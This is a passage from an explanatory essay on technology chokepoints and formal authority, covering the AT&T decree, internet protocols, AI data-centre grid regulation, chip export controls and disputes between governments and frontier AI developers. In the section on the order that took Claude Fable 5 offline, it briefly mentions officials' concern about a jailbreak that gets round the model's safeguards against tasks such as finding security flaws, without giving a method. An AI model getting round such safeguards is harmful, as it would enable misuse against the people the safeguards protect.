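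Until 1954 the two groups received citations at the same rate. From 1955, when companies could already expect the decree, the Bell patents received more. On average, each received 0.020 citations a year from other companies on top of the 0.115 it would otherwise have received, an increase of 17%. The difference had disappeared by about 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

| Who cited the Bell patents | Change in citations |
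|---|---|
| All other companies and inventors | +17% |
| Start-ups and individual inventors | +32% |
| Large, old companies | about +6% |
| Four companies that already had access | none |

If Bell's technology had simply become more fashionable in 1955, the four companies with earlier agreements, such as General Electric, should also have cited it more. Total citations to Bell's patents rose even though Bell itself cited them slightly less than before. Citations are an imperfect measure, because patent examiners add some of them and a citation does not show that anyone made a product.

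Most of the patents (58%) had their main use outside telecommunications, and all of the measured increase came from there. Free patents made no detectable difference in the telephone business. Bell's local companies, still the main buyers of telephone equipment, kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so a competitor could now copy the telephone but had almost nobody to sell it to. The published version of the study (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) again found a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

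This case comes close to testing what happens when the law changes and know-how stays the same. Bell Labs was as capable in 1957 as in 1954, but inventors elsewhere started to build on its work because they no longer needed AT&T's permission. Where AT&T also controlled the customers, that control, rather than the need for permission, had been the real obstacle. Regulators addressed it in 1968 by striking down the ban on attaching other companies' devices to the telephone network.

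Xerox also had to license its patents, but it did not control its customers. Mamrak found that innovation in copiers did rise, led by Japanese competitors who developed smaller desktop machines.

Gordon Moore, one of Intel's founders, believed that the government's case against AT&T had allowed the independent semiconductor industry "to really get started". He was recalling his own industry's origins, and Bell had begun licensing the transistor before the case was settled in 1956. But if he was even partly right, the government helped create the conditions in which a company like Intel could acquire a chokepoint of its own.

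### Protocols that nobody owned

The decree also kept AT&T out of the computer business. When researchers at Bell Labs wrote the Unix operating system in 1969, AT&T could not sell it as an ordinary product, so the company licensed it cheaply to universities. In 1983 programmers at Berkeley released a version that included TCP/IP, the *protocols* (rules for exchanging data) on which the internet runs.

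Many governments wanted different standards from the internet's. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) describes the plan from the late 1970s for a complete set of international standards called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). According to an Internet Hall of Fame article, almost every government actively opposed adopting the internet, which they regarded as a non-standard American technology. The organisation honours the internet's pioneers, so "opposed" may be too strong, but most European governments and the European Commission would not pay for research on it. In the United States, the Commerce Department supported a rule that, from 1990, required computers bought by the government to include OSI.

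TCP/IP won anyway. In a mailing-list discussion of Russell's article *OSI*, Noel Chiappa, who had worked on the internet's early protocols, attributed this to its head start. Users wanted to reach other people, more of whom were already on the internet, and didn't care whose design was more elegant. Another participant recalled that the American armed services had gone to great trouble to keep TCP/IP usable despite the OSI rule. An agency could comply by buying a computer with OSI and then use something else.

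The US government was on both sides of this contest, so the outcome was not simply a victory of capable engineers over the people formally in charge. The Defense Department had paid for TCP/IP, owned the network on which it first ran, and required every computer on that network to switch to it on 1 January 1983. Government money supported TCP/IP for years before there was much commercial demand. The Defense Department's early order had more effect than the later purchasing rule. Under Arthur's model, the likely reason is that the order came when the network had only a few hundred computers, whereas by 1990 it had hundreds of thousands.

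The board that oversaw the internet's standards had formal authority over them but could not impose a choice that engineers opposed. In 1992, when the network was running short of addresses, the board chose an OSI protocol to replace part of TCP/IP. Engineers revolted, the board backed down, and it lost its final say over standards. Crocker (2013), who had helped manage the standards process, disputed Russell's account of the episode in another message on the mailing list. He thought the OSI protocol had had a reasonable chance of winning on its merits, and that people were angry because the board decided before they had finished comparing the candidates.

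The people who designed TCP/IP became famous, but they had no power to block others from using it. Anyone could read the specifications for free and build on them without a licence. Lock-in was as strong as with the PC, since replacing the protocols would have meant changing millions of machines, but nobody held a patent or copyright that would have let them use that lock-in to gain control.

### Skill or legal right

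One reading of these cases is that influence goes to whoever holds a chokepoint. This explains why IBM lost influence while it still had more engineers than any of its rivals, and why Microsoft gained influence with a product it had bought. But the reading can easily become circular. If we call something a chokepoint just because its owner ended up with influence, no case can contradict the reading.

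To avoid that, we have to judge beforehand how long a substitute would take and what it would cost. The BIOS would have looked like a chokepoint in 1981, but it delayed Compaq by little more than a year, while the 386 delayed AMD by more than five. Even a good estimate can turn out wrong, because a company that uses its chokepoint gives everyone else a reason to replace it. IBM's attempt to collect royalties in 1987 united its competitors, and the dispute over Starlink has made European governments more willing to pay for their own satellites.

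Influence usually required both legal rights and skill. Copyright did not stop other companies from replacing IBM's BIOS, because their engineers were good enough to write a new one without copying. Intel's 386 was harder to reproduce without a licence, so Intel's refusal to grant one mattered. Outside telecommunications, other companies had the skill to use AT&T's patents and lacked only permission, so the law could remove the obstacle at once. A government cannot do the same where the obstacle is know-how that only one supplier has. Export controls on advanced chips depend on this, since they work only as long as the buyer can't make the chips itself.

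These cases don't include any company that failed so completely that it was forgotten. Historians write about the chokepoints that mattered, and rarely about a company that held an essential patent for two years before a better idea made it obsolete. The record therefore probably makes chokepoints look more durable than they usually are.

### Who decided inside the firms that bought computers

A company that controlled a chokepoint could raise prices or decide what came installed on a new PC, but it had much less say over how its customers organised their work. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1999), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, found that American firms that used more computing also tended to give front-line workers broader jobs, let them make more decisions and organise them in self-managing teams. The managers they surveyed believed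 that computers had increased the skill workers needed and the autonomy they had.

The two changes were *complements*, meaning each was worth more when a firm also made the other. As with the electric motor, buying the machine was only part of the investment. In the published version, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) added new products and services as a third complement. They tested for complementarity by checking whether firms tended to adopt the changes together and whether those that did were more productive.

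Complements also make a reorganisation harder to reverse. In a hypothetical firm, computers alone raise profits by 2, self-managing teams alone lower them by 1, and both together raise them by 6. If the firm has both and gives up its teams, it loses 4. If it gives up its computers instead, it loses 7, which is more than the 6 it would lose by giving up both. Managers may still have every right to take decisions back from their staff, but doing so will cost the firm more than it would have before the computers arrived.

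These findings support a modest version of the third and fourth premises. Managers did pass decisions to people closer to the work, and they had a reason not to take them back. But the people who gained influence were mostly the firm's own skilled workers, and managers did not have to consult Intel or Microsoft. Good management might also explain the statistics, since a well-managed firm might have bought more computers and trusted its workers more without either change depending on the other.

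## What the AI build-out is changing in power, chips and investment

A firm that bought computers in the 1990s could plug them into the electricity supply it already had. A large AI *data centre*, a warehouse filled with computers, can need as much power as a city, so someone has to build power lines and power stations for it. By August 2026, developers had asked to connect more than 1,800 large projects to the main Texas grid, about 90% of them data centres. They requested a total of 474 gigawatts (GW), while the most the grid had ever supplied was 91 GW (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

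Today's data centres are much smaller than the ones developers are requesting power for. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) cites a Harvard-led estimate that 403 of the largest American sites used about 82 terawatt-hours in a year, or about 2% of the country's electricity. That is an average of only 23 MW per site, while the average request in Texas is for about 260 MW. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because developers request their highest expected demand rather than their average use, but the difference is still large. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $200 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024, and have spent far more each year since.

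The first premise of the argument for capability is that infrastructure reorganises around a dominant technology. This therefore already looks true of electricity supply, although most firms still make little use of AI. It is less clear that the technology determines the form of the new infrastructure, because many people besides AI companies have to agree before anyone can switch on a data centre.

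### From a chip order to a grid connection

Suppose a developer wants to build a 1,000 MW data centre in Texas.

| What the developer needs | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Chips | A designer such as Nvidia, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips |
| Money | Lenders, and usually a tenant such as an AI company |
| A site | The landowner, and local officials if the developer wants a tax break |
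| Environmental permits | The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality |
| A grid connection | The local utility and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid, under rules set by the state's Public Utility Commission |
| Permission to switch on | ERCOT |

Chips are the largest cost. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that a data centre of this size would cost $50 to 60 billion, with about $35 billion going to Nvidia. AI chips need a fast kind of memory that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in quantity. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, which supplied people who build their own PCs, so that it could supply larger customers such as data centres.

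Power costs much less than chips. At the latest auction price in the mid-Atlantic states, reserving 1,000 MW of power-station capacity for a year would cost about $119 million. The electricity itself would add several hundred million dollars. But if $35 billion of chips lose their value evenly over five years, each month of delay wastes about $580 million. A developer can therefore afford far more than the usual price for power that comes sooner.

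Some developers get power sooner by building their own power stations. Chevron plans a gas plant in West Texas solely for a Microsoft data centre, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). A site that never connects to the grid doesn't need ERCOT's consent, but it still needs a state air permit and gas turbines, which a few manufacturers sell years in advance. Insull spent years persuading Chicago's hotels and factories to give up their private plants, and some of the largest electricity customers are now building such plants again.

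Developers who do want a grid connection often apply in several places and build in only one. Texas officials have tried to make this expensive. Under draft rules for projects of 75 MW or more, a developer who withdraws would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20% of what remains of its deposit, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The industry and some legislators objected, and the commission may allow larger refunds.

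### Who pays for new power stations

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, and for Washington, D.C. It holds auctions to pay power station owners to be available in a future year. *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (The Energy News Beat, 2026) reports that the price rose from about $29 a day per megawatt for 2024/25 to $325 for 2028/29, and total yearly payments from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion. The $325 was the most that federal regulators allowed. *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* (Phillips, 2026) reports that PJM used a simulation to estimate the price without a cap at about $555. Even so, PJM bought 6,831 MW less in the July 2026 auction than it thought it needed, and the auction brought in only 525 MW of new or improved generation.

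PJM's independent market monitor, Joseph Bowring, attributed 38% of the $16.4 billion to data centres. His figure was preliminary, and he has argued for making data centres buy their capacity in a separate auction. PJM also expects data centres to account for 30 GW of the 32 GW growth in peak demand between 2024 and 2030.

Households pay part of these costs. In June 2025 New Jersey's utility board said PJM's auction prices were the main reason monthly bills were rising by $23 to $28. Maryland's official representative for utility customers complained that hardly any of the data centres behind the increase were in his state.

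In January 2026 the Trump administration and the governors of all 13 states served by the grid operator PJM agreed that it should hold a special auction for new power stations by September, and that data centres should pay for them. PJM proposed contracts of up to 15 years. On 29 September, the day before bidding was due to open, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) suspended the plan for five months. FERC accepted most of the design but thought PJM had not justified how it divided the cost between areas (National Law Review (2026), in *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*). In a formal statement supporting FERC, apparently its first in a FERC case for at least five years, the Energy Department wrote that large users, "not American households", must fund the generation they require (Howland (2026), in *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*).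 PJM filed a revised plan a month later and now hopes to open the auction in March 2027.

PJM also proposed changing who loses power in a shortage. A new data centre could connect without bringing matching generation if it agreed to reduce its power use before an emergency. FERC rejected this on 9 October because it appeared to discriminate against large users and, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*, because it would intrude on the states' authority over retail customers. FERC commissioner David Rosner thought that data centres without a critical function should lose power before ordinary customers, but he told Utility Dive that state regulators had to make that rule (FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

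A 2025 Texas law requires new electricity users of 75 MW or more to have equipment that lets their supplier cut them off in an emergency. The state could do this alone because its main grid lies within its borders and mostly outside FERC's authority. Data centres in Texas and Virginia use the same computers, so the difference in how they are treated comes from the law.

FERC has also pushed grid operators to connect data centres faster. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to offer new kinds of service to customers with power stations on site. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives the example of a 1,000 MW user with 900 MW of its own generation. That user could buy 100 MW of guaranteed service, and PJM would plan lines and capacity only for that amount. The user would need equipment to stop it drawing more from the grid if its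 own plant failed.

In June 2026 FERC told all the regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large users or propose new ones. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if they didn't (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). In November PJM proposed to study new data centres and new power stations together in a 12-month process, which it expects to be twice as fast as the current one. Developers would have to wait until late 2027 to apply.

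FERC has been less willing to let a grid operator refuse customers. It denied a complaint in which Bowring asked it to establish that PJM could turn away large users it could not supply reliably. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed with Bowring that PJM had no way to moderate the growth in demand, RTO Insider reported, but he opposed "rationing" connections and wanted PJM to bring new power stations online sooner.

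### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection through ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, and told officials to approve no more until it was finished. A year earlier he had called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". According to Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, the state had since asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, and only 28 had replied. Abbott said he ordered the audit because companies had failed to answer. ERCOT stopped letting data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more switch on, and postponed Batch Zero, its first joint study of large projects.

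The order did not cover data centres with their own power stations or those outside ERCOT's territory. Developers had proposed more than 150 sites of 25 to 75 MW, which only had to complete a survey. Within weeks Abbott announced that several large companies had complied. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the order "all hat and no cattle" and wanted new laws.

On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres until ERCOT had finished. A private gas plant needs an air permit, so this order could delay projects that the first order had missed. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) described the order as the latest step in the governor's efforts to slow data centres before the November election.

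The permit pause ended on 13 November, ten days after the election, when Abbott's office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how the projects might affect communities. The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, although ERCOT's full findings were not due until 10 December. *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026) was by then calling Abbott the "outgoing" governor. The pause on grid connections had apparently not ended by 28 November, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. A data centre with its own gas plant could get its permits again after eight weeks, while one that needed the grid was still waiting after almost four months. Together, the two orders favoured companies that could afford their own power stations.

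It is hard to find a data centre that the pause prevented. ERCOT was already preparing to sort serious projects from speculative ones, and in September it conditionally placed 204 projects, with 66.4 GW of demand, in its top tier. It put another 158 in a second tier and excluded 373, with 302 GW, from Batch Zero. The demand in these groups adds up to more than the 474 GW reported in August, so any count of the queue is approximate. The top tier alone would still raise the state's record demand by almost three-quarters if developers built all of it. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission, said in June that much of the demand in the queue would never arrive.

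The legislature's 2025 law may matter more in the long run than the governor's orders. In November the commission's staff proposed a standard contract to carry it out. A large user would pay the full cost of its connection equipment and a minimum bill based on its contracted demand. ERCOT could give the user's share of the lines to someone else in some circumstances. Developers would then have less reason to reserve power they didn't expect to use.

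### Chips that China cannot buy

The United States has much firmer control over who gets the best AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them and Taiwan's TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Its rules also applied to many chips made abroad with American technology, so a Taiwanese factory could not simply take over the orders. American officials used a legal right to control a chokepoint that private companies in three countries had created.

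Nvidia first adapted to the rules by reducing the speed at which its chips exchanged data to below the limit, and sold these versions in China as the A800 and H800. A year later the department changed the limit to cover them, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 the government restricted that chip too, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. Within months the government allowed sales again in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25%. Chinese companies needed the chips as much as before, so these changes in what Nvidia could sell came mostly from decisions in Washington and Beijing.

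The controls did not stop Chinese companies from building good models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia designed to satisfy the first rules. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the same year that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He had a reason to say so if he wanted the ban lifted, but Chinese companies' willingness to buy weaker versions of the chips supports his claim.

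China has also found it hard to replace ASML's machines. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced machines to China. In 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC surprised many observers by using older machines to make a fairly advanced processor for a Huawei phone. That method takes more steps, which makes it harder to produce working chips in large numbers. The controls seem to have limited Chinese developers' supply of chips more than their skill in using them.

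The same controls gave China a stronger reason to use its own chokepoints and to build up its chip industry, which it had already been subsidising for years before 2022. It restricted exports of gallium and germanium, and later of several rare-earth metals, all of which foreign manufacturers need. The American controls also created a market for smugglers. In December 2025 American prosecutors described one network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's chips.

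Most other countries depend on foreign companies for AI computing. Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries, about one in six, had data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of those that other organisations could use. A government without one can regulate how its citizens use AI, but it cannot order the operator of a data centre in Virginia to keep serving them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. US policy on these countries' access to chips had changed twice in four months, while their own ability to make them had stayed the same.

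### Spending ahead of use

Investors are paying for data centres well before most businesses use AI heavily. In autumn 2023 fewer than 4% of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. Two years later the figure was only about 10%. The bureau then began asking about use in any part of the business, and the share rose to almost a fifth. Much of that increase came from the broader question, so comparing the two series doesn't reveal how fast adoption grew.

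*AI agents*, which carry out tasks with little supervision, were less widely used than simpler tools in 2025. The consulting firm McKinsey found that 23% of the organisations it surveyed that year were expanding their use of agents somewhere in the business, but no more than 10% were doing so in any single function, such as marketing or IT. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and its respondents work mostly for larger companies, so these figures are likely to be too high for business as a whole.

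Data centres can be busy even when few firms use AI. The Census Bureau counts a firm that uses AI once a fortnight the same as one that uses it all day, and a few heavy users can fill a large site. AI companies also use a great deal of computing to train their own models. Factory owners mostly waited to buy electric motors until they needed a new building, whereas investors in AI are paying for the supply before most customers have reorganised their work. If the customers take as long as the factory owners did, today's chips will be obsolete before the largest gains arrive, though the power lines will last much longer.

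### What models can do, what investors expect and what authorities permit

People want these data centres because of what AI models can do. Their design also depends partly on the models, since training a large one requires thousands of chips with fast connections between them. But a grid operator has to find the same amount of power whether the computers on a site train a model or mine cryptocurrency, and ERCOT's pause applied to both. AI companies' leverage over electricity supply comes mainly from how much they are willing to spend, so a company with a better model but less money would have less leverage.

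Investors' expectations can change much faster than AI models. When PJM proposed its special auction in July 2026, it planned to buy about 6,800 MW. By early November it might have needed as little as 630 MW because utilities had cut their forecasts of demand from large users, according to analysts cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). AI models had not become less capable in that time. The utilities may have learned that some projects were speculative, but a rule change may also have affected their forecasts. PJM's revised plan charges areas according to the expected growth of their large users, so a utility that predicts less growth will pay less.

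Public authorities' decisions on whether to grant permission have so far affected the timing and cost of data centres more than their number. FERC delayed an auction by at least five months, and by late November Abbott's audit had held up grid connections for almost four months. If a state refuses altogether, the project may move to another state. New York has adopted a statewide moratorium, for example, while Pennsylvania's governor wants to supply data centres faster. Washington is in a stronger position over chips, because a Chinese company that can't get a licence has no equally good supplier elsewhere.

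AI's needs are arguably setting the terms for public infrastructure. POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026) reports that the Energy Department asked FERC in October 2025 to consider how to connect large users in a "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory manner". Much of what followed dealt with how to connect them, and FERC would not establish a power to refuse them. Texas began issuing permits again before its audit was complete. Households in states with few data centres were already paying more while regulators argued about how to stop it.

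But most of these authorities wanted data centres for their own reasons, such as investment, jobs and competition with China, so their approvals are weak evidence of the companies' influence. The disputes over costs and emergencies are better evidence, because they set the interests of AI companies against those of other customers. FERC decided that PJM could not make data centres cut back first in an emergency, which the industry presumably welcomed, but it did so partly to protect the states' right to make that rule. It also suspended PJM's auction, largely because the proposed division of costs might have left households paying for data centres. The governors of PJM's states had all promised to steer the cost of new power stations towards data centres that neither bring their own supply nor agree to cut back. Whether they can keep that promise depends partly on state regulators, who decide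 how each utility divides its costs among its customers.

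## Who can stop or redirect a frontier AI developer

The companies that train the most capable AI models, known as *frontier developers*, formally answer to many other people. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, suppliers can withhold computers, customers can refuse the terms, and governments can fine the company or forbid a sale. If influence follows capability, people with these rights should lose whenever they disagree with the people who build the models. Since 2023, rights holders have tried to use several of these rights against developers who objected, with mixed results.

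### OpenAI's board and its staff

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, and in 2023 the charity's board still controlled the company that made ChatGPT. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and hardly anyone disputed their right to do so.

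Within three days of OpenAI's board firing Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

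The directors had the formal right, but the staff had the know-how and could take it to Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the computers. Without such an employer, their threat to leave would have been much weaker. The threat also depended on nearly all the staff acting together, and a few dozen engineers could not have exerted the same pressure.

The board's right still gave it some bargaining power. Altman needed the directors' consent to return, and to get it he accepted an outside investigation and stayed off the new board until March 2024.

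### The officials who supervise charities

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control and make it a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Investors wanted a simpler structure, and SoftBank could reduce a large investment if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025. But state attorneys general have a duty to protect charitable assets. Those of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it had its offices, had authority over the proposal.

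In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the company. It completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company, and Microsoft held about 27%. The Foundation could appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee could order the company not to release a model. On safety questions, the directors had to consider the company's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.

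The two attorneys general changed OpenAI's plan without going to court, though neither could have trained a model. They could do this because OpenAI's investors wanted legal certainty that only these two officials could give. They were not the only source of pressure, since former employees, charities and Elon Musk, who had sued OpenAI, were also campaigning against the original plan. OpenAI still got rid of the old limit on investors' profits. Almost the same people also sat on both boards at first, and directors are unlikely to remove themselves.

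### Who controls Anthropic

At Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, the founders have both the know-how and a majority of the votes on general matters. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of those votes, so public shareholders cannot outvote them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body intended to have five independent trustees, holds another special share and can appoint and remove a majority of the directors.

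The Trust may not be an effective check on Anthropic's founders. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it would run the company only after enough founders had left. A repeat of OpenAI's crisis is therefore less likely at Anthropic.

The founders are less free in dealing with suppliers. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. thezvi puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the leases alone equal more than six years of sales at that rate. The payments will be spread over years and sales have been growing fast, but a company with such commitments can't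 easily choose to grow slowly.

No single customer has much leverage over Anthropic. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none accounted for more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

### Cutting off a customer

Developers can also use their own rights against customers. Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI, has long let users choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's, later bought Cursor. On 28 August 2026, after the purchase, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date.

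An earlier case shows how much a customer's ownership can affect its access to a model. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut the access of Windsurf, a similar program, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. After OpenAI's purchase fell through and another company bought Windsurf in July, Anthropic restored its access, though Windsurf's product and Anthropic's models had barely changed in those weeks.

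In both cases the developer had the capability and, subject to its contracts, the right to choose its customers. The threat of withdrawing a model is strongest against a customer that has built its business on that model alone. Cursor could still offer Anthropic's and Google's models as well as its own, so if it lost OpenAI's it would lose some users but stay in business.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's terms of use

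American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also held that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

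On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label normally applied to companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The department signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, an under secretary, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

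Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits, because it could not see what the department asked Claude to do and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. SpaceX, by contrast, can change a satellite link while soldiers are using it.

The department had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
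|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation still in force |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government, but that the Department of War was free to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit judges thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, they considered the way Anthropic trains Claude enough of a risk to justify excluding the company, even if it can't access the model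 afterwards. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the law used to exclude Anthropic also required malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's products were "definitely supply chain risks" (reproduced in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

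So far Anthropic has kept its two limits, and the department has kept its right to exclude the company. Hegseth had said in February that many other vendors would accept his terms, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. Anthropic's refusal therefore probably had little effect on what the military can do with AI. If Claude had been the only good model, the department would have had to accept the limits, do without Claude, or use the Defense Production Act.

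The exclusion has not crippled Anthropic either. The $200 million agreement was small for a company with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Investors valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November. The larger risk was that contractors would also drop Claude from their other work. Anthropic told the Washington court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Lin's injunction removed much of that risk, so the company's position depended on a court as well as on its models.

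The government also still wanted Anthropic's models. CNBC reported that the military used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws.

Supporters of the department say it should never have to depend on a supplier's permission. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that a company can decline the government's business but shouldn't become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". This is a good argument for avoiding such contracts, or for having a second supplier. It doesn't justify the most far-reaching part of Hegseth's order, which was that contractors stop using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

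The Washington ruling gives the government more leverage over other developers. It can now treat an American supplier's usage limits as a security risk without showing that the supplier meant harm, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes. Unlike Anthropic, a smaller company that relied on defence work might give in.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

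At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter containing an order about two models it had released days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The order came from the Commerce Department, though some headlines attributed it to the White House. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter.

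The department used export controls, as it does for chips. Under these rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. The order therefore covered all foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could still use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were American, so within hours it switched the models off for everyone, according to a company statement quoted in Willison (2026).

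Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way of *jailbreaking* Fable 5, or getting round the safeguards that restrict tasks such as finding security flaws. The company thought the problem was narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written explanation. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls of its kind. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

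This case is the strongest evidence for formal control over a frontier developer. The two parties wanted different things, and without the letter the models would have stayed online. Commerce Department officials could not have built Fable 5 or switched it off themselves, but they could rely on Anthropic to switch it off because anyone who deliberately breaks American export controls risks prison.

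The order also worked because customers used Fable 5 on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran. If the model had been on customers' own machines, like the versions of Claude that the Pentagon had installed, Anthropic could not have turned it off.

Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had lost its best product for nearly three weeks without any such process.

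### Pauses that no regulator ordered

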